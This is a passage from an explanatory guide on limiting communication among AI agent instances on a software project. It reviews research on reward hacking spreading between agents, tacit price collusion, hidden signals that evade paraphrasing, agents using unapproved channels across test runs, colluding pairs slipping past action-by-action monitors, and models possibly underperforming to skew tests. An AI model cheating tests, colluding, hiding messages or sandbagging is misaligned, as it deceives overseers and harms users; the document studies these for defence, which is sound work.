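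Identical choices become dangerous when they strain a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. They all requested places for their jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, so the remedy in this case might be more communication. A billing developer who wants varied designs would do better to give the instances different starting instructions or use different models than to rely on keeping them from communicating.

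### Smaller groups

The size of a group can matter as much as whether its members talk. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and had the group work out which country the flag belonged to. In the main experiment, GPT-4o agents exchanged messages in pairs. Shaw reports in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, that the groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents and that average accuracy was highest in groups of 16.

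As groups grew, they agreed on the wrong country less often but split more often between the right answer and a plausible rival. In one run with the French flag, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical bands of red and white. Each additional agent brought another piece of the flag, but many pieces fitted both countries, so both sides kept finding support.

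Shaw stresses that the figure of 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating, so a developer can't conclude that a billing team of a dozen is small enough. The agents were more accurate after talking than in their first guesses, so the experiment isn't evidence for stopping agents from talking. Accuracy also depended on how heavily they relied on one another. When every agent could see every other agent's guess, instructions on how to use those guesses raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. When agents talked in pairs, fairly strong encouragement to rely on their peers worked best, and the strongest worked less well.

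### How cheating spreads

Contact can also spread bad conduct among instances that would behave well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat by exploiting a flaw in how a program grades their work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the predictions and analysis before each one.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the billing project, the faulty test might expect the wrong tax on one sample invoice. An instance could cheat by adding a line that returned the expected total for that invoice alone, instead of reporting the error.

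When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Limiting contact would not have prevented the cheating in the first round, when 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

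Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Agents with cheating neighbours may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the experiments in which Vaid decided what each agent would see are better evidence that exposure causes cheating.

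The agents had no hidden plan, and their instructions prohibited the cheat. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, and that the record also gives them a working method when every honest solution has failed. An instance that reads its teammates' code to learn good practice can pick up a cheat in the same way. Limiting which code each instance can read therefore limits how far one cheat can spread, even in a team where no instance intends harm. It would also reduce the risk that a developer sees a dozen instances using the same forbidden shortcut and mistakes them for colluders.

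Some restrictions would do little to stop this kind of spread. Removing authors' names probably wouldn't help, because lone agents copied a working cheat about as often from an anonymous snippet as from a teammate whose work had been accepted. Removing the labels that marked work as accepted or rejected reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 74. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Keeping rejected work out of the record might be safer, though Vaid has not tested this.

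A fresh context seems to reduce cheating. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. So the limited notes that make handoffs harder may also stop some bad habits from passing to the next instance.

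But a complete ban on messages would also block warnings, one of the best defences against cheating. In teams where one member had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A billing developer who restricts messages could still give instances a fixed way to report a faulty test to the whole team.

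The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different pattern with other models and another kind of cheat. They trained some agents in a way that led to cheating, then showed those agents' code to ordinary agents as examples. When given ten examples from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A developer would need to test the particular model and the kinds of shortcut its work allows.

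On difficult problems, cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one type of cheat became more common along the chain, and the justifications in the code became more persuasive. But on the full set of problems, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheats in the delivered work, though separate reviewers could reject genuine solutions.

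### Collusion without messages

A ban on messages does less to prevent deliberate collusion when agents can see one another's actions. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game, for example, matched one another's prices even without a direct channel. Matching prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard. A better test is how far the price stays above the competitive level.

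In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents built on a DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They exchanged no messages, but each could see the other's past prices. Their prices settled 22% above the competitive level.

A standard argument from economics explains how this can work. Suppose a seller earns C per round while both keep prices high, D in a round when it undercuts its rival, and N per round once the arrangement has collapsed and both compete. Let δ be the value the seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's, and ρ the chance that the rival notices the undercutting. Once it does, both compete from then on. High prices can last only if, for each seller,

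δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

If C is 10, D is 14 and N is 6, a seller that is sure to be caught needs a δ of at least 4/8 = 0.5. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 4/5 = 0.8. High prices are therefore harder to sustain when sellers can observe less of each other's behavior. By the same argument, one impatient seller should be able to undermine the arrangement, because both have to meet the condition.

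Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions and several other differences between sellers, with ten runs of each version:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one told to value only immediate profit | 10% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three alike, all patient | 36% |
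| Four alike, all patient | 11% |
| Five alike, all patient | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened the collusion considerably but did not end it. The difference in model size barely affected the final price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to reach it. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one. With five sellers, prices stayed near the competitive level and never stabilised.

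The effect was smaller with a newer model. Two patient GPT-5 mini agents priced 57% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 36% when one agent was impatient and to 42% when one could not see the other's past prices. These differences therefore disrupt collusion less easily than the word "fragility" suggests. An instruction to avoid collusion worked much better, bringing two patient agents' prices below the competitive level, but a developer can't count on a misaligned model to follow it.

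Siloing is the closest match among the anti-collusion measures, since it can also prevent an instance from seeing what its partner has done. Other parts of the result apply less well. Five sellers have trouble keeping prices high because any one of them can undercut the rest. But in the billing project, a dishonest writer and a dishonest reviewer may be enough to get a flawed change accepted, so ten honest colleagues who never read the code offer no protection.

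Rival sellers also profit from betraying each other, whereas misaligned copies of one model might all want the same outcome. If a copy gains nothing by betraying the others, D equals C and the threshold in the formula is zero, however little the copies can see. Siloing could still keep them from learning facts they need to carry out a plan, but it would not stop them from trusting one another. Pricing experiments cannot show how often misaligned copies would share an aim.

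### Signals and channels that remain

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) found that paraphrasing can weaken hidden signals, but *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) warns that it cannot remove them reliably. In 2026, OpenAI agents in separate test environments shared an unapproved message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Anderson describes Claude Mythos 5 instances that coordinated across supposedly independent test runs.

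A developer can't judge a restriction only by the messages it blocks. A badly designed restriction can even encourage collusion. In one case, a 200-character limit left honest agents unable to follow their own review rule.

### Measuring harm instead of talk

*Colosseum* measures collusion by its effect on the team's work. Let F be the team's score, x* the result of normal cooperation, and x the result when some agents may be colluding. The loss is

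F(x*) − F(x).

In an invented example, six agents divide programming tickets and normally score 100. Two of them secretly keep the easy tickets, which leaves urgent work undone and lowers the score to 88. The loss is 12 points regardless of what the two wrote to each other. *Colosseum* also compares how far the suspected pair and the other agents each fell short of what they could have gained individually. If the pair fell short by less, it has an advantage.

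A secret channel gave pairs with ordinary instructions some advantage in about 58% of the 19 models tested. But when a separate model rated their messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, the rating rose by at least one point in only about 11% of the models. When the researchers told the pairs to maximise their own joint reward, both figures were 79%.

Even then, suspicious talk was a poor guide to behaviour. Across the models, the rating had a weak negative correlation with the pair's advantage (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the selfish ones). Some agents planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". A developer who looked only at messages could miss pairs that gained an advantage without suspicious talk and punish others that didn't carry out their plans. With 19 models, the correlations are too uncertain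 to show that talk and action are unrelated in general.

With ordinary instructions, the secret channel had little effect on the team's overall result, so many of the pairs that gained an advantage would hardly count as colluding if collusion were measured by harm to the joint goal. The channel also let each pair communicate more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy. Closing such a channel might therefore prevent some favouritism but also remove some useful planning.

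The harm a pair could do depended on its members' roles. In a simulated hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments, which had fewer ways to influence the result. An instance that approves changes to billing software has similar power over other instances' work.

Cutting connections between agents can also make false claims harder to detect. In a meeting-scheduling task, dishonest agents each falsely claimed that a different colleague was unavailable all week. Belief in these claims often stayed low in networks where every agent could reach any other directly or through one intermediary, because honest agents could check with someone nearby. Auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion in *Colosseum*'s tests, as did verifying claims instead of relying on what other agents said.

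Harm is harder to measure in a real project than in *Colosseum*, whose tasks are small enough for researchers to define a score and know or calculate the best result. Nobody knows how good the billing software would have been without collusion. The developer could compare it with similar work by a trusted team, but a 12-point difference might come from an ordinary mistake. The developer would get a clearer answer by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers let through with and without a restriction.

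## Weighing the cost and choosing where to restrict

Planting known faults can show how much harm a restriction prevents. The developer also has to find out how much the restriction hinders an honest team, and whether the protection justifies it.

### Measuring the cost

The most direct method is to compare teams on the same tasks with and without the restriction. Suppose the billing developer picks 40 tasks from earlier projects and knows the correct result of each. One team exchanges messages freely, while a second team of fresh instances of the same model has all its messages paraphrased. Comparing the teams task by task removes much of the variation in difficulty, which makes a small loss easier to detect. A single instance with all the information then does the same tasks. If it outperforms both teams, the developer may not need a team, which would eliminate most of the messages that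 seemed to need restricting.

Restrictions can slow work down as well as lower its quality. An instance that starts with a wiped memory may complete nearly as many tasks as before but take twice as many steps, so the developer also has to record time and computation, including what the paraphraser uses. Missed warnings are harder to count because the finished software may show no trace of them, but the developer can test for them by planting warnings. For example, the developer could tell one instance that a table of tax rates is out of date, then check whether the instance using the table hears about it in time.

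Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, built a test framework around this kind of comparison. They paired every test of a defence under attack with a test of the same team when nobody was attacking. If B is the share of harmless tasks that a team completes correctly, the cost of a defence is

ΔB = B(without the defence) − B(with the defence).

In one set of tests, several agents repaired different faults in the same software project at the same time. One defence, which resembles paraphrasing, had the agents read a separate model's summaries of their tools' output instead of the output itself. This lowered the share of faults repaired by 9.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, whether or not anyone attacked.

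Another defence was a monitor that checked each action before the agent could carry it out. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. The retries presumably took time, which ΔB does not measure.

A developer can do all this without knowing whether the model is aligned, because the tests compare finished work with results the developer already knows. An instance that does the work properly gets the same score whatever its motives.

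A misaligned model could still distort the result. If it wanted freer communication, it could deliberately work badly whenever the developer restricted it, so that the restriction would seem to reduce performance more than it does. It could also make the restriction seem less harmful than it is, by spending some of its effort on its own plans when it could talk freely, which would make the unrestricted team look worse.

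As a check, the developer could include tasks that an instance can finish alone. Paraphrasing should not affect these, so a drop in the restricted team's score on them would point to deliberate underperformance or a mistake in the test. The developer could also repeat the comparison with a weaker model that it trusts, though that model may depend more or less on messages. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random because agents may behave well only when they expect scrutiny. For the same reason, the developer should mix the test tasks into ordinary work.

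People can bias the measurement too. Idowu and colleagues argue that the team that tunes agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. That team would also have a reason to exaggerate how much a restriction hinders legitimate coordination.

### An early measurement of the trade-off

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) was among the first papers to measure both the benefit and the cost of defences in a team of agents. It studied malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, not collusion. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and an attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the team mix chemicals that explode. Agents that believed the message often passed it on in their own words.

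The researchers tried two kinds of defence. They gave some agents safety instructions to beware of suspicious messages or to act against their spread. They gave others a "vaccine", a false memory of refusing a malicious request or of both refusing it and warning their colleagues. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents carried out. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier.

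| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to act against the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. With one version of GPT-4o, an instruction to act against the spread prevented every explosion but cut the acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. A developer who measured only explosions would have missed this drop. The vaccines had no such side effect, so a defence does not always make agents less cooperative.

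Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of how well agents work together. Their defences also changed how suspicious the agents were, without restricting what they could write. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much paraphrasing or siloing would hinder legitimate coordination.

### When a restriction pays for itself

Once the developer has estimated the cost of a restriction, a short calculation shows what would justify it. Let C be this cost, which the developer bears whether or not the model is aligned. Let L be the loss the instances would cause by colluding, p the probability that they would collude if nothing stopped them, and r the fraction of the loss that the restriction would prevent.

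Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. With it, the developer pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The restriction is worthwhile if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

Dividing by rL gives the break-even probability, C / (rL).

In an invented example, restricting messages delays the billing software and costs €10,000 (C), and colluding instances could divert €2 million (L) in customers' payments. If the restriction would prevent half the loss, r is 0.5 and the break-even probability is €10,000 / (0.5 × €2 million), or 1%. If it would prevent only a twentieth, r is 0.05 and the break-even probability rises to 10%. Overestimating r by a factor of ten therefore has the same effect on the decision as overestimating p by a factor of ten.

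Testing against the wrong threat can give a misleading value of r. In Hagag and colleagues' software tests, a lone compromised agent planted a vulnerability in 72% of runs without a defence and in 12% with the monitor. A developer might take this five-sixths reduction and set r at 0.83. But when two agents colluded, they succeeded in 30% of runs both with and without the monitor. The monitor judged actions one at a time, and each agent's actions looked harmless by themselves. A guardian agent that also remembered earlier actions did no better. The samples were small enough to hide a modest benefit, but the results don't justify an r near 0.83 for collusion. The attacks also followed fixed scripts, and a real colluder could adapt to the defence.

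The threshold also depends on the task. If colluding translators could do only €5,000 of damage to the billing software's help pages, L would be 5. With C = 10 and r = 0.5, the restriction would be worth its cost only if p exceeded 400%, which is impossible.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody has a good way to estimate p, because developers have no record of genuine collusion by models comparable to insurers' records of house fires. They can still use the rule if they can tell whether p is above or below the threshold. Someone who thinks p is between 0.5% and 5% should accept a restriction with a threshold of 0.1% and reject one with a threshold of 10%. The rule doesn't settle whether to accept one with a threshold of 1%, because that falls within their range for p.

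The risk also does not average out over many projects the way the risk of fire does over many houses. If copies of one model work on 100 projects, the model's hidden aims are probably similar in all of them. The developer might lose nothing for years and then lose heavily on every project at once. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing €2 million as equal to a certain loss of €20,000, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost €2 million should restrict its instances at a lower probability than the formula gives.

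A restriction can cause harm of its own. If h is the expected value of that harm, the condition becomes

p × r × L > C + h.

Suppose a badly designed message limit has a 1% chance of leading honest reviewers to accept faulty code, at a cost of €500,000. Then h is 5, and the 1% threshold in the first example rises to 1.5%.

The 200-character limit described earlier, which made a rule about checking logs impossible to follow, caused this kind of harm when combined with a reward. Cahyono found that colluding pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model, after he told them the reward had stopped. Wiping both agents' memories ended this in every case. Replacing one agent while the reward continued was less reliable. With GPT-6 Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when he replaced both agents. Developers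 testing a restriction should therefore use fresh instances for each condition, since habits from one test could carry over into the next.

Restrictions can also weaken other defences. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents may be unable to report collusion if they cannot communicate easily. This lowers r, because an honest instance that notices a planted flaw may have no way to tell anyone.

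Sometimes, though, C is negative. A reviewer that starts without the writer's context may find more faults, and then separating the two is worthwhile even if p is zero.

### Restricting everywhere or by role

The simplest policy is to apply the same restriction to every instance. *AgentLeak* (2026), a study of privacy rather than collusion, gives an idea of how much this can reduce task success. In 50 scenarios where agents could share no sensitive data with one another, their success rate dropped to between 35% and 65%. The paper recommends passing on only the fields that a task needs and enforcing this in software.

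Restricting communication by role is meant to place limits where they do the most good. Writers of connected code need one another's exact names, reasons and warnings, so much of the harm from a general restriction would fall on their work. Reviewers need less from the writers, and they decide which changes enter the billing software. If colluders need a reviewer's approval to do serious damage, separating reviewers from writers could prevent much of that damage while disrupting far less legitimate work than a general restriction would. In the programming tests that used operating-system permissions to keep planning, coding and review apart, the separation also did little overall harm.

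In the billing project, writers could share design notes and ask one another questions. Reviewers would see the requirements, the code and the test server's results, but no messages from the writers. The reviewers could still ask questions from a fixed list.

This separation has to apply to each instance for the whole project. An instance that writes the rounding code on Monday and reviews the payment code on Wednesday already has the writers' plans when it starts the review, and so does a new reviewer given a writer's notes. The developer would need to keep separate notes for the two roles and never move an instance from one to the other.

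Even strict separation leaves the writers free to plan together. They could divide a flaw among three modules so that each looks correct to the reviewer who sees it. They could also put a signal in the code for reviewers that run on the same model. The developer would be safer having a different model or a person review the payment code, which adds to the cost but only for a small part of the project.

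### Blocking messages or checking them

A developer can leave a channel open and check what passes through it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, in which an agent attaches evidence to certain claims about what has happened. The system can handle claims that a set of tests passed, that an agent wrote a file or contacted a server, or that a particular person approved a request.

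Suppose a billing writer wants to tell a reviewer that the rounding tests passed. The process would work like this:

1. The writer asks a separate service to run the tests.
2. The service records the result in a log that allows additions but no changes, and that the writer cannot edit.
3. The writer attaches the record to its message, and another service that the writer does not control signs the whole message.
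4. Software on the reviewer's side checks the signature and the record, then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

If the writer had run the tests itself and merely reported the result, the software would mark the claim as unproven.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies or forgeries. It accepted 10 of the 712, marked 76 as unproven and rejected the rest. An ordinary messaging standard for agents would have accepted all 712, because it does not check whether claims are true. The 10 that got through all relied on outdated evidence. In five of them, the sender cited passing tests, but the code had since changed and the same tests had failed. A reviewer could guard against this by refusing any result older than the latest change to the code.

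The system added little overhead for honest agents. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims, and the two failures involved web servers that had returned errors. A message with one claim was 7 to 13 times its normal size, but software reads the evidence, so it need not use any of the recipient's context. Checking a message took about a millisecond, and the sender waited about a second for the evidence to become available. If the billing team sent 1,000 such messages, the senders would wait less than 17 minutes in total.

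The experiment tested false claims but did not test collusion. A signed record can show that a writer ran a set of tests, but those tests may be too easy to expose a flaw the writer planted. The record cannot show that the writer did nothing else, because the writer chooses which records to attach. The message can also include ordinary text, such as a request for a favour. The system depends on a trustworthy signing service. A reviewer who is colluding with the writer may also accept an unproven claim, so software outside both instances should block any approval that lacks proof.

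Other software checks whether a message follows the rules of an exchange. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a program between two agents bargaining over two goods. The program was designed to return messages that broke a rule, such as offers made out of turn, and to flag suspicious ones before passing them on. It also recorded every message.

They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models. When agents used a set message format, they reached agreement in every trial, with or without the checks. The checks barely changed the average value of the deals, which went from 75.8% to 78.2% of the maximum for the smaller model and from 83.5% to 82.8% for the larger one. Results varied less between trials with the checks, especially for the smaller model. This suggests that simple rule checks need not hinder honest agents, although it is much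 easier to write rules for bargaining over two goods than for five days of programming.

Rule checks also miss lies that follow the rules. In the same researchers' auctions, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 trials with each model. The larger model's winning bids always matched the value given in its instructions, but the smaller model's matched only once. A developer who checked only the format and the final result would have seen no difference between the models.

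### The case for broad restriction

Recording a channel protects nobody unless someone notices the problem in time. Suppose colluding instances need k messages to make a plan, an auditor reads a fraction s of all messages, and the auditor recognises a collusive message with probability d. If each message gives an independent chance of discovery, the chance of catching the plan is

1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ.

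Suppose an auditor reads a tenth of the messages and recognises half of the collusive ones among them. The auditor then has a 23% chance of catching a plan that takes five messages. Reading every message raises this to 97%. But if the instances have disguised their plan well, the chance of recognising each of the five may be close to zero, and reading more messages will hardly help.

Some evidence suggests that d is often low. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested monitors that read agents' messages and probes that read a model's internal activity. The messages rarely showed the collusion, which limited what any text monitor could find. The probes had looked very successful on earlier tests, but mostly because they detected the instruction to collude, which a developer would not expect to find in a real case. A probe trained on free choices detected the decision itself, but no monitor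 could yet do so without many false alarms.

Knowing about the monitoring may not deter agents much either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or thoughts generally made collusion only slightly less severe, and in one version made it significantly worse. When Cahyono fined colluding agents and sent them an audit message naming the violation, collusion fell from 83% of rounds to 19% with GPT-6 Luna, but only from 100% to 82% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and to 86% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

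A ban on messages, by contrast, works even if nobody can recognise a collusive message. It can also prevent the damage, whereas an auditor who finds the plan after payments have gone out cannot recall them. These are good reasons to restrict broadly when the possible loss is very large and irreversible, or when nobody has time to read the records. Even then, the ban works only if it also covers shared files and other indirect channels, and if the instances cannot coordinate without communicating.

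### Choosing restrictions for the billing team

The developer should compare each measure with the next cheapest option, not just with doing nothing. The table continues the invented example, with amounts in thousands of euros and L = 2,000. Each row adds a measure to those above it. The last column shows how likely collusion would have to be for the added measure to pay for itself.

| Measures | Total cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability of the added measure |
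|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers from writers | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17% |
| Also record and check messages | 3 | 0.45 | 0.67% |
| Also ban messages between writers | 12 | 0.50 | 9% |

For example, the ban adds 9 to the cost and prevents another 0.05 of the loss, so its threshold is 9 / (0.05 × 2,000), or 9%. A developer who puts p at 3% should leave out the ban, because the expected saving after costs is 18 with it and 24 without it. Comparing all three measures only with no protection would lead the developer to adopt the ban too, since together they are worth adopting at any probability above 1.2%.

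Given these numbers, the writers could keep sharing design notes and warnings, and the developer would log their messages. Any message a reviewer relies on to approve a change would have to include the test server's own result for the current version of the code. Instances that translate the help pages could work alone.

The payment code needs stricter treatment because most of the €2 million is at risk there. The developer could assign it to a few writers, stop them from exchanging free-form messages with the rest of the team, and have a person approve each release. The writers could still send warnings using a fixed form.

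The developer can then replace the invented figures with measured ones. If reviewers still let planted flaws into the payment code, the developer should next have a different model or a person review it. Banning messages between writers would disrupt more legitimate coordination and would not make a dishonest reviewer any stricter.
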